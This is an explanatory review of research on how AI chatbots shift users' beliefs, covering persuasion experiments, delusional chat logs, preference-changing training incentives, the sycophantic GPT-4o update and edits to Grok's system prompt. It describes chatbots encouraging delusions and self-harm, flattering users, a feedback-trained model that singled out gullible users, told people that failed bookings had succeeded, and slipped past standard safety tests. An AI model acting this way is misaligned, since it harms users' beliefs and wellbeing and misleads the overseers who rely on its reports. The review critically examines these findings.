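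The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. Between the second and third ratings, the neutral ratings that had started high fell as well, while those that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about where they were. The researchers take this to mean that the persuasion lasted, but the neutral ratings could also have been falling toward the same level, only later. To tell which, we would need to compare the total change from the first rating to the follow-up, separately for ratings that started high and those that started low, and the paper doesn't report this. Randomly choosing whether the chatbot pushed a rating up or down would have avoided the problem. The basic income experiment also set its assistant against each person's existing view, but its researchers measured the control group's drift in the same direction, so the drift cancelled out.

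Even a lasting change in these ratings might not be a change in values. A person who comes to see the teacher's action as less immoral may still care just as much about children, but have thought of a mitigating circumstance. The chatbot had instructions to raise such considerations. Participants also didn't consistently change their views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers, which again suggests that the shift was narrower than a new moral outlook.

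Teng and colleagues state that participants were unaware of the persuasion, but they inferred this from participants finding the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and did not ask them directly. They also suggest that AI's influence may last longer than people's, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions wears off within about three days. But the experiment had no human persuaders, and conforming to an opinion is different from discussing one for five minutes. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a single chatbot conversation changed attitudes in the short term, but the change had disappeared by a follow-up more than two weeks later.

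### Signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments in which researchers choose the topic can miss what users bring to an assistant themselves. Sharma and colleagues, half of whom worked for Anthropic, used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They graded each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions on a scale from none to severe, and separately looked for signs that harm had occurred.

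| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant | None detected |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions, in different parts of life, to the assistant | 0.018% |

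Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. These rates cover all uses of Claude, including a lot of programming. Moderate or greater potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

An assistant can have the potential to harm a user without actually harming them. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it, and may use that power well. A user who asks an assistant whether she is a good person gives it similar power, and the answer may not harm her.

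The classifiers counted harm as actual only when the conversation contained evidence of it. Some users told Claude it had opened their eyes to a conspiracy, and then ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". At the reported rates, the sample contained about 720 conversations with signs of distorted belief and 270 with signs of distorted action.

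These counts are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so. The zero for value judgements is the least informative, because a person whose priorities have gradually changed may not regret it, and Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, not the same person over months. The counts could also overstate Claude's influence. In conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude was most often agreeing with something the user already thought, and a transcript can't show what the user would have believed otherwise. The study also doesn't compare Claude with the friends who might otherwise have told a user that her partner was a narcissist.

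In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations with signs that a user had adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted or judged against their own values, presumably because many of them had realised it. User ratings are therefore least useful as a warning when someone has been misled and doesn't know it. Developers who train on these ratings can also make the problem worse.

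The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed, people had become more willing to confide in them, or different people were leaving ratings.

### Nineteen users who developed delusions

The most serious cases come from people who sought out researchers or a support group. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own account or their family's, had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

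The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Some users believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and others believed they were being watched. One began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. The chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21% of their messages, and in more than a third they told users that their ideas or actions had grand significance.

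Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, though the researchers defined it broadly enough to include restating what the user had said, which any attentive listener does. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages. People who are already deeply involved are more likely to express romantic interest, so this doesn't show that romance kept them talking.

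The chatbots responded inconsistently to danger. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in at least 17% of cases. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

These records show what such conversations contain, but not how often they happen. Moore and colleagues accepted only people who reported harm, and left out records without evidence of delusions. They had no diagnoses and no comparison group, so they couldn't establish whether the chatbots caused the delusions, worsened them or became part of ones that would have developed anyway. Technology has long featured in delusions. A classic account from 1919 describes patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling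 them through invisible wires. Unlike that machine, the chatbots in these records answered their users and often agreed with them.

### How small averages and severe cases fit together

If one user in 1,000 moved by 3 SD and nobody else moved, the average shift would be 0.003 SD, less than a tenth of the covert effect on basic income. In that experiment, 1,154 members of the covert group answered the final survey, so about one of them would have been such a user, and no analysis of averages would have found that person.

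The basic income experiment also measured something different from the studies of real conversations. Velez and his colleagues compared an assistant that had a hidden instruction with the same assistant without it. If both versions flattered their users or made them more dependent over the eight weeks, the comparison would not have detected it, because both groups would have been affected. The result of 0.034 SD measures the effect of one kind of instructed influence, not the unintended influence that Sharma and Moore were looking for. To measure that, researchers would need to compare people who use an assistant with similar people who don't.

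Readers can also easily mistake a rate per conversation for a rate per person. If the one in 1,300 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs were spread evenly across users, about a third of people who had ten conversations a week would have at least one such conversation in a year. If a small number of users account for most of these conversations, as the 19 records suggest may happen, far fewer people are affected, but each of them is affected repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues' data are not enough to tell which is the case.

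ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025. If an assistant with that many users seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, that would be 8,000 people, and a survey of a few thousand users would probably not include any of them.

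## How a system can shift users without anyone intending it

The assistant in the eight-week experiment kept mentioning basic income because it had been given a hidden instruction. The logs of the 19 users who developed delusions are full of chatbots encouraging beliefs such as one man's that he had discovered faster-than-light travel, which nobody would instruct a chatbot to do. Researchers have identified several ways a system can influence users without such an instruction. Training can reward it for changing what users want, it can learn from users' ratings which people to try to influence, and its agreement can strengthen the opinion that prompted it. Some of the evidence comes from live products, and the rest comes from simulations and invented examples, which show that these effects are possible but not that they occur in practice.

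### When changing the user pays

Developers usually train AI systems as if people's preferences never changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a model in which preferences can change, including in response to the system's own actions. In this model, a person's state of mind includes anything that affects how she judges the system, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state of mind comes with its own scores for everything the system might do, and each action the system takes may change her state of mind. Because she may score the same action differently in January and in December, the developer has to decide which scores to add up.

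In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Ordinary Bob doesn't want to see them. Showing them to him turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he remains one for as long as the system keeps showing them. If it stops, he reverts. Each version of Bob scores the two actions like this:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
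|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the developer trains the system to maximize the sum of Bob's scores, and Bob scores each step as he feels at the time. If the system leaves him alone for n steps, the total is 10n. If it converts him, he scores the first step −100 and each of the remaining n − 1 steps 100, for a total of 100n − 200.

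| Number of steps | Total for leaving Bob alone | Total for converting him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Converting Bob to conspiracy theories isn't worthwhile for a system that plans one or two steps ahead, but it is the best policy for one that plans three or more. The developer asked only for a satisfied Bob, but Bob gives higher scores once he is converted. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person who can change once and can't change back. If the changed person would give a higher average score in the long run than the unchanged one could, then over a long enough period the system scores highest by changing the person.

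A critic could say that the invented scores unfairly determine the result. If ordinary Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should score the first step at −1,000, and then conversion would give a higher total only from the 13th step on. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could raise his own scores in the same way, and each could keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's. Adding up their scores makes sense only if both Bobs use the same scale, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

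One remedy, scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences, works for ordinary Bob because the system then loses 100 at every step where it shows him conspiracy theories. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measured his preferences, the system gains 100 at every step by showing him more, indefinitely. If he later loses interest, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him back, because the scores still depend on his initial preferences. Measuring his preferences again may not help either, because if the system has kept showing him conspiracy theories, he will probably ask for more. In the year-long case, an assistant trained on the woman's January preferences would still be steering her towards promotion in December.

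Scoring a system by its user's initial preferences can also lead it to push the user away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes.

They compare eight possible objectives, and each fails somewhere:

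| Whose judgement the system tries to satisfy | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Converting Bob pays from the third step |
| The user's at the end | Converting Bob pays even over a single step, because only converted Bob's scores count |
| The user's at the start | The system holds people to old preferences, or makes Derek a miserable poet |
| The user's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help her develop any further, and still makes Derek a poet |
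| The user's at each moment, with a ban on altering how her preferences develop | The ban excludes good influence too, and often leaves the system nothing to do |
| The user's now, with no thought for later steps | Clickbait still pays, because its costs come later |
| One set of preferences that somebody has chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose, and serving those preferences can still change the user for the worse |
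| That of every version of the user, none of whom may do worse than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies, as in Bob's case |

Developers can't solve the problem just by training systems to optimize for short-term results, as the entry on clickbait shows. Misleading headlines win clicks today but lose readers' trust later, and avoiding them was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring training that optimized for longer-term results. But converting Bob becomes worthwhile for a system when it optimizes for the longer term.

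A better formula may not solve this problem. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI trainer deciding whether to nudge a tired user, Diana, to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her every time. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores as Bob. Many people would object to converting Bob and approve of nudging Diana, but a formula that uses only the scores has to treat the two alike. Somebody therefore has to judge which changes are legitimate, and the developer can't leave that judgment to the training.

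So far, these are only calculations of what training could reward. Carroll and colleagues used toy examples and left tests with real people to later research. A developer who scores a model on one reply at a time gives it no credit for what a user will like next month, so training doesn't reward slowly changing the user's tastes. The incentive appears when developers start to reward the model for keeping users satisfied over months or for getting them to come back.

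A flatterer at court has a similar incentive, since a king who has come to need praise is easier to please than one who hasn't. But the flatterer has to devise the plan himself, and his rivals would gain by exposing him. Training can produce the same policy without anyone devising it, so nobody has a plan that could be exposed.

### Learning whom to work on

Training a model on users' ratings can teach it to identify the users who are susceptible to manipulation and target them, much as a salesman on commission learns which customers will buy the extended warranty and saves his pitch for them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. One language model played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers trained another, the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct,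 to earn good ratings.

In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. In another, they asked a chatbot to book tickets, but its booking tool returned an error. The researchers set up the simulated users to reward some bad answers, for example by giving the booking assistant low ratings whenever it mentioned the error. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every case. Within a few rounds of training on the ratings, it was encouraging the therapy users' harmful desires and telling other users that failed bookings had gone through.

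Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of therapy users who rewarded harmful encouragement to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else suitable advice. The descriptions included a hint that the 2% were gullible, but the model still learned to single them out when the researchers removed the hint. A random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, about two with a susceptible user, so someone who read the sample might conclude that the model was fine.

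Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language failed to detect the harmful behaviour. With 2% of users susceptible, the model scored the same as before the training, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always included a justification of the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often a plan to deceive her for her own benefit.

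The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed in examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data. This hardly reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on the safety tests. Second, they had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

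The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues decided in advance that some would reward harm, so their results show that a model can learn to find such users through training, but not how common they are. They also used Llama-3-8B, a weak model even in 2024, though they saw similar harmful behaviour emerge in Google's Gemma 2 models, which were up to three times its size. A company that trains on ratings learns from millions of customers, each of whom sees only her own conversation, whereas a salesman learns from a few hundred and his colleagues can overhear his pitch.

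### Ratings in live products

Meta has tried a milder version of this training on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emojis ("Love" reactions) that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They trained a model to predict which replies would earn a heart, then trained chatbots to score well on that prediction as well as on helpfulness and safety. One version gave hearts a small weight and another gave them a larger one. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of these versions or to a chatbot trained without hearts.

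Hearts rose by 9.7% with the small weight and by 28% with the larger one, but both versions scored worse on Meta's own measures of helpfulness and safety. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. With too much weight on hearts, the chatbot ended its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often left a heart when they said goodbye. The predictor also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since people seldom leave a heart on a refusal.

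Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so a rise of 28% means about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week, which matters to a business. They weren't trying to change anyone's opinions, and they measured reactions rather than beliefs.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update of GPT-4o to all its users. OpenAI believes the update's changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory of a user's past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

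Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn.

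OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should catch flattery that people tire of. However, Bob was safe with a system that looked two steps ahead but not with one that looked ten. A measure of long-term satisfaction would also reward flattery that people learn to enjoy, and a new outlook that makes them easier to please.

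The simulated therapist singled out susceptible people, but OpenAI doesn't describe the update as doing so. There is some evidence that released models treat people differently according to how well they take criticism. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, about 3,300 messages that invited agreement. They counted how often a model went along with a claim that it should have corrected or qualified. The models did this in 34% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when she seemed open to it, so the users who most needed correcting were the least likely to be corrected. But a language model wrote the messages for fictional users, and the experiment can't show whether training on ratings caused this behavior.

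### How much of the blame belongs to feedback

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human choices between AI answers, the kind developers use in training, to see how much people's ratings reward agreement. In one, paid crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In another, with choices made by people in five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

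The exception should worry companies that train on their own users' votes. In one set of votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, people who had made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim preferred the more agreeable answer by 23 points. For the same kind of claim, the international group slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The results may depend on who rates the answers and how they are asked.

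Sycophancy can also begin before a developer collects any ratings. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 30 openly available models, using 741 copies saved at different stages of training. Each test gave the model a moral judgement it had supposedly just made, for example that it was wrong to put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. A user then disagreed without offering new evidence. Most of the models already tended to give way before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training made the tendency stronger in some models and weaker in others, typically by about 11 percentage points. It also largely determined which questions a model gave way on.

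Developers can increase sycophancy while aiming at something else. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models to be warmer raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user also stated a belief.

Automated scoring can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write scoring instructions for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained small models on 20 such qualities. Each model agreed inappropriately more often than one trained for the opposite quality, by 3 percentage points on average. The researchers had picked these qualities because they seemed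 likely to reward agreement, and qualities picked at random had no consistent effect. Still, a developer could easily choose supportiveness as a goal and might never read the scoring instructions a model wrote for it.

### How agreement feeds on itself

Even if a model never changes, its agreement can build up over a conversation. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled this with a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are, but she starts out 50% sure. Each round of conversation has four steps:

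1. She voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so seven times out of ten.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as news reports. If vaccines are safe, each report has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring and a 2/5 chance of being alarming. If they are dangerous, the chances are the other way round.
3. The chatbot passes on one report. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one gives her whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
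4. She updates her belief.

Suppose that in the first round she happens to say vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot draws one report of each kind. A sycophantic chatbot passes on the alarming one. She assumes it picked at random, so she reasons that she had a 3/5 chance of seeing an alarming report if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe. Her belief that they are dangerous becomes

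(0.5 × 3/5) ÷ (0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 2/5) = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%.

She is now more likely to voice the same worry in the next round and get another alarming report, which would raise her confidence to 69%. Each alarming report multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. After 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure of something false.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, from never to always. They counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Sycophancy in one round out of ten was enough to raise the rate significantly. A chatbot that invented reports at random, whatever the user had said,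 misled fewer simulated users, so false information wasn't the whole problem.

The sycophantic chatbot was then restricted to true reports. When the user voices her worry, it passes on a reassuring report only if both available reports are reassuring, which happens 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5). She therefore receives an alarming report 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. A user who is nearly sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in nearly every round, so the true reports she receives continue to support her false belief. The restriction led to fewer confident false beliefs, but they still became more common as sycophancy increased.

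Warning users that the chatbot may be sycophantic also helped. A warned user works out how sycophantic it is as she goes along. Far fewer warned users were misled, but when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds, they were still misled more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was usually obvious enough for them to discount it. Even with both precautions, the risk stayed above the impartial level once the chatbot was sycophantic in a fifth of rounds. For warned users, a chatbot that selected true reports did more damage than one that made reports up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

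The unwarned user is rational only in a limited sense, because she reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot. The result for warned users is more troubling, since they understand how the chatbot works. But all these users hear only from the chatbot for 100 rounds. A colleague who mentioned reports regardless of what the user thought would reassure her 60% of the time and gradually pull her back towards the truth.

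It is hard to say how sycophantic real chatbots are by the model's standard. Chandra and colleagues take a rough figure of 50% to 70% from earlier tests of leading models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that models in the same tests behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, but abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. Even 14.7% is within the range in which some warned users were misled.

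Suspicion also failed to end one real user's delusion. Eugene Torres, an accountant who first used a chatbot for office work, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues note that his delusion continued even after he eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy. A single case can't show how well warnings work in general.

### Tests on people

Batista and Griffiths tested a similar idea on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, GPT-5.1 showed them another set of three. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8, 10, 12. These numbers fit both her guess and the real rule, so they give her no reason to reconsider.

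Only 5.9% of participants who used GPT-5.1 with its normal behavior found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw even numbers chosen without regard to their guesses. The normal chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as versions that the researchers had told to be sycophantic. When the researchers told it to contradict people's guesses, 14.1% found the rule, which wasn't reliably better than the 8.4% who found it when the chatbot confirmed their guesses. Making a chatbot always disagree may therefore be a poor way to correct sycophancy, and showing people evidence chosen without regard to their opinions seems to work better. But the task was a five-minute puzzle with little at stake, and participants had no deeply held beliefs to defend.

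Personal quarrels are closer to what people bring to their assistants. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. After brief conversations with a sycophantic model, people were more convinced that they were in the right, less willing to repair a conflict, and more trusting of the model. Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations that might distort their beliefs. If trust leads people to rate sycophantic models highly too, a company that trains on those ratings will make its next version even more sycophantic.

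Memory could carry this process from one conversation to the next. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user directly before her message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The rise was only 2.4 points when a long run of unrelated science and mathematics questions separated the profile from the message. The effect in a real product may therefore depend on where the system places the stored profile.

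People have always been able to do this to each other. Chandra and colleagues mention King Lear and his flatterers, and pairs of teenage friends who keep confirming each other's gloomy thoughts until both become more anxious and depressed. But a like-minded friend agrees with the woman in the year-long case because he holds the same view. If she changed her mind about basic income, he would argue with her, so she at least learns from his agreement what one other person thinks. The chatbot in the model supports whatever opinion she has just voiced.

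## Whether the harm differs in kind or only in degree

Unlike a sycophantic assistant, the friend in the year-long case has opinions of his own, but that may not make the assistant's influence a different kind of harm. Most of the features that seem to set AI apart have precedents in advertising, propaganda, cults, family life or recommendation feeds. Comparing each feature with its closest precedent helps show whether it is new.

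### Could a person commit the same wrong?

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, compares an AI persuader to a thermostat. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, switches the heater on or off to bring it closer to a target, and measures again. In Rosenberg's version, the user takes the place of the room and a paying sponsor sets the target, such as getting her to buy something. The system then works in a loop:

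1. It tries to influence the user.
2. It detects her reaction.
3. It adjusts its tactics.
4. It repeats these steps to get as close as it can to the sponsor's objective.

In his main example, a man who wants a new car sits in a coffeehouse, wearing glasses that add computer-generated images to what he sees. While he looks away, the glasses place a simulated couple at the next table, and he thinks he is overhearing strangers chat about a car they have just bought. When his face shows more interest in the engine than in the sound system, the couple talk about the engine.

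Swindlers have long planted accomplices in a crowd to praise the goods, and good market traders change their pitch when a customer loses interest. Rosenberg lists several imbalances that he thinks have no equivalent among human salespeople. For example, the system reads the user's real emotions while displaying fabricated ones, and a platform can learn over time what works on her while appearing to her as many different characters. A cult can come close to this, since its members can greet a newcomer with pretended warmth, compare notes on what moves her, and send whichever member she seems to like best. But a cult needs several people for each recruit, while a company could treat millions of users this way at once.

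The thermostat comparison also makes persuasion look easier than it is. No sensor measures belief as directly as a thermometer measures temperature, and the man may smile at the couple and still dislike the car. The closest technique in the experiments on political persuasion was having a second model choose each reply, which added very little to the persuasiveness of leading commercial models. Those systems worked from typed text, so glasses that track faces might do better, but that is still a prediction.

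The loop is not wrong in itself. A good tutor tries an explanation, watches the pupil's face and tries another. In a shorter essay, Rosenberg (2026) would allow such loops for medicine, health and education if the user opts in. The persuasion in the coffeehouse scene is wrong because somebody else chose the goal and hid it from the man, which human persuaders also do.

The harm may differ in kind because an AI assistant has no stake in what it argues. McKenna (2025) examines the argument that human persuaders have "skin in the game" and AI has none in *Sophistry on steroids?*. A canvasser either believes in his cause or has to look as if he does. A language model will argue that eating meat is wrong and then, if asked, that it is harmless, without commitment to either view. McKenna compares it to a sophist, someone who supplies arguments for any conclusion a client wants. Barristers do something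 similar, but everyone in the courtroom knows that someone has hired them.

But having a stake doesn't make people honest. As McKenna points out, people often lie because they have something to gain. The woman does lose some information when she talks to an assistant instead of a friend. If the friend keeps arguing for a basic income at dinners where everyone is tired of the subject, she at least learns that he means it.

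The assistant also can't be won over as a friend can, and Tomaino thinks people argue less with AI partly because they don't get the satisfaction of changing someone's mind. The closest human case is a call-centre worker with a script, who has no authority to agree with the customer. In an ordinary argument, a good objection makes the other person hesitate, and the objector can see from this that it was good. An assistant's reaction is an unreliable sign. A sycophantic assistant gives way to bad objections, while others resist good ones. In a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG, described by MIT Sloan, a model defended its suggestions harder when people challenged them, even when the suggestions were wrong. Either way, the woman learns little about the quality of her objection. But readers can't persuade a book either, and nobody thinks they are wronged by that.

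Unintended influence seems a better candidate for a new kind of wrong, but parents have always exerted it. They shape a child's values more deeply than an assistant shapes an adult's, and they start before the child can object. Much of this is unplanned, as when a girl picks up her father's contempt for the neighbours from remarks he has forgotten making. But he has to live with the daughter he has influenced and usually wants her life to go well, while a training process has no such tie to the user.

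A recommendation feed is a closer precedent. Its makers train it to win clicks or viewing time, and users' tastes may shift in a direction nobody chose. However, a feed selects from things other people made, while an assistant writes its own answer to each user's question. That makes the assistant's influence more personal and harder for anyone else to see.

McKenna avoids the puzzle of machine intentions by treating AI as a persuasive technology, like radio, whose owners have the intentions. This doesn't cover unintended effects, such as those of OpenAI's sycophantic update. The wrong there looks more like negligence than manipulation. It resembles a manufacturer selling a heater without checking it for carbon monoxide, a kind of negligence that existed before AI.

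None of these features, then, lets an assistant wrong the woman in a way that no person or company could before. No human persuader has ever combined them all, and the combination could make old wrongs much easier to commit and harder to detect, but it doesn't change what is wrong with those wrongs.

### One instruction for every user

The owner of a national newspaper can decide what a million people will read the next day. The operator of a chatbot can do something similar without needing editors or printers to cooperate.

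On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide". When a baseball podcast's account asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then described attacks on white farmers in South Africa.

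By the next day, xAI had reversed the change and said the edit had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). A single edit had altered answers across a large platform, but people noticed almost at once because it was so crude and because Grok was answering in public, where anyone could compare its replies. If a private assistant had added the same claims only when users asked about South Africa, each user would have seen one answer that looked relevant.

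xAI then made quieter edits to Grok. Fortune (2025) reported in July that users were complaining that Grok had shifted to the right after xAI newly instructed it to assume that some media information was biased. In one reply, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. The New York Times later recreated older versions of Grok from its past system prompts and gave them 41 political questions written by a research centre at the University of Chicago, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

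By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They had moved its answers to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage from the Times in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). An owner can therefore reach every user with one instruction and still not fully control what the chatbot tells them. The tests measured Grok's answers, and nobody knows how many readers changed their minds.

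Even a tiny effect could matter with so many users. The covert assistant in the eight-week experiment moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve and people begin evenly divided, that shift moves about 1.4 people in 100 from one side to the other. Among 50 million users, that would be nearly 700,000 people. But the experiment found no clear rise in support for the policy, so the real number might be close to zero.

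### The case for doubting the danger

Simon argued in September 2026 that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. A campaign has to do both, unlike an experimenter with paid volunteers. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. With a million dollars, a campaign could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000, which is a worthwhile gain, though persuasion would still be far from free.

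In the 2026 US midterm elections, Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used AI chatbots to text voters, though he told a reporter he was "personally pretty against AI". According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a campaign using such a system gives a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. The system can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what people care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

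Here AI is an open advocate. A voter who receives a text from a candidate's campaign can tell which side it is on, even if she doesn't realise that a machine wrote it, and she can ignore it, as most people apparently do. Tadepalli reports that at one campaign only 1.7% of the voters contacted replied to the chatbot, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. An hour is much longer than most canvassers get on a doorstep, but only 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters contacted talked to the chatbot for that long.

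Tadepalli finds no sign of AI persuasion in the overall results either. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, Democrats beat the polls by about four points in key races. Foreign propagandists have also had little success. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

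People may also be harder to fool than this worry implies. McKenna draws on work by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and others, who argue that humans evolved to watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. If they are right, there may be a limit to how persuasive any technology can become. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people's convictions tended to change little, even after they had repeatedly read AI arguments. Those who were easier to persuade trusted AI more and were more agreeable and extraverted. They also enjoyed thinking things through more, so they were not simply gullible.

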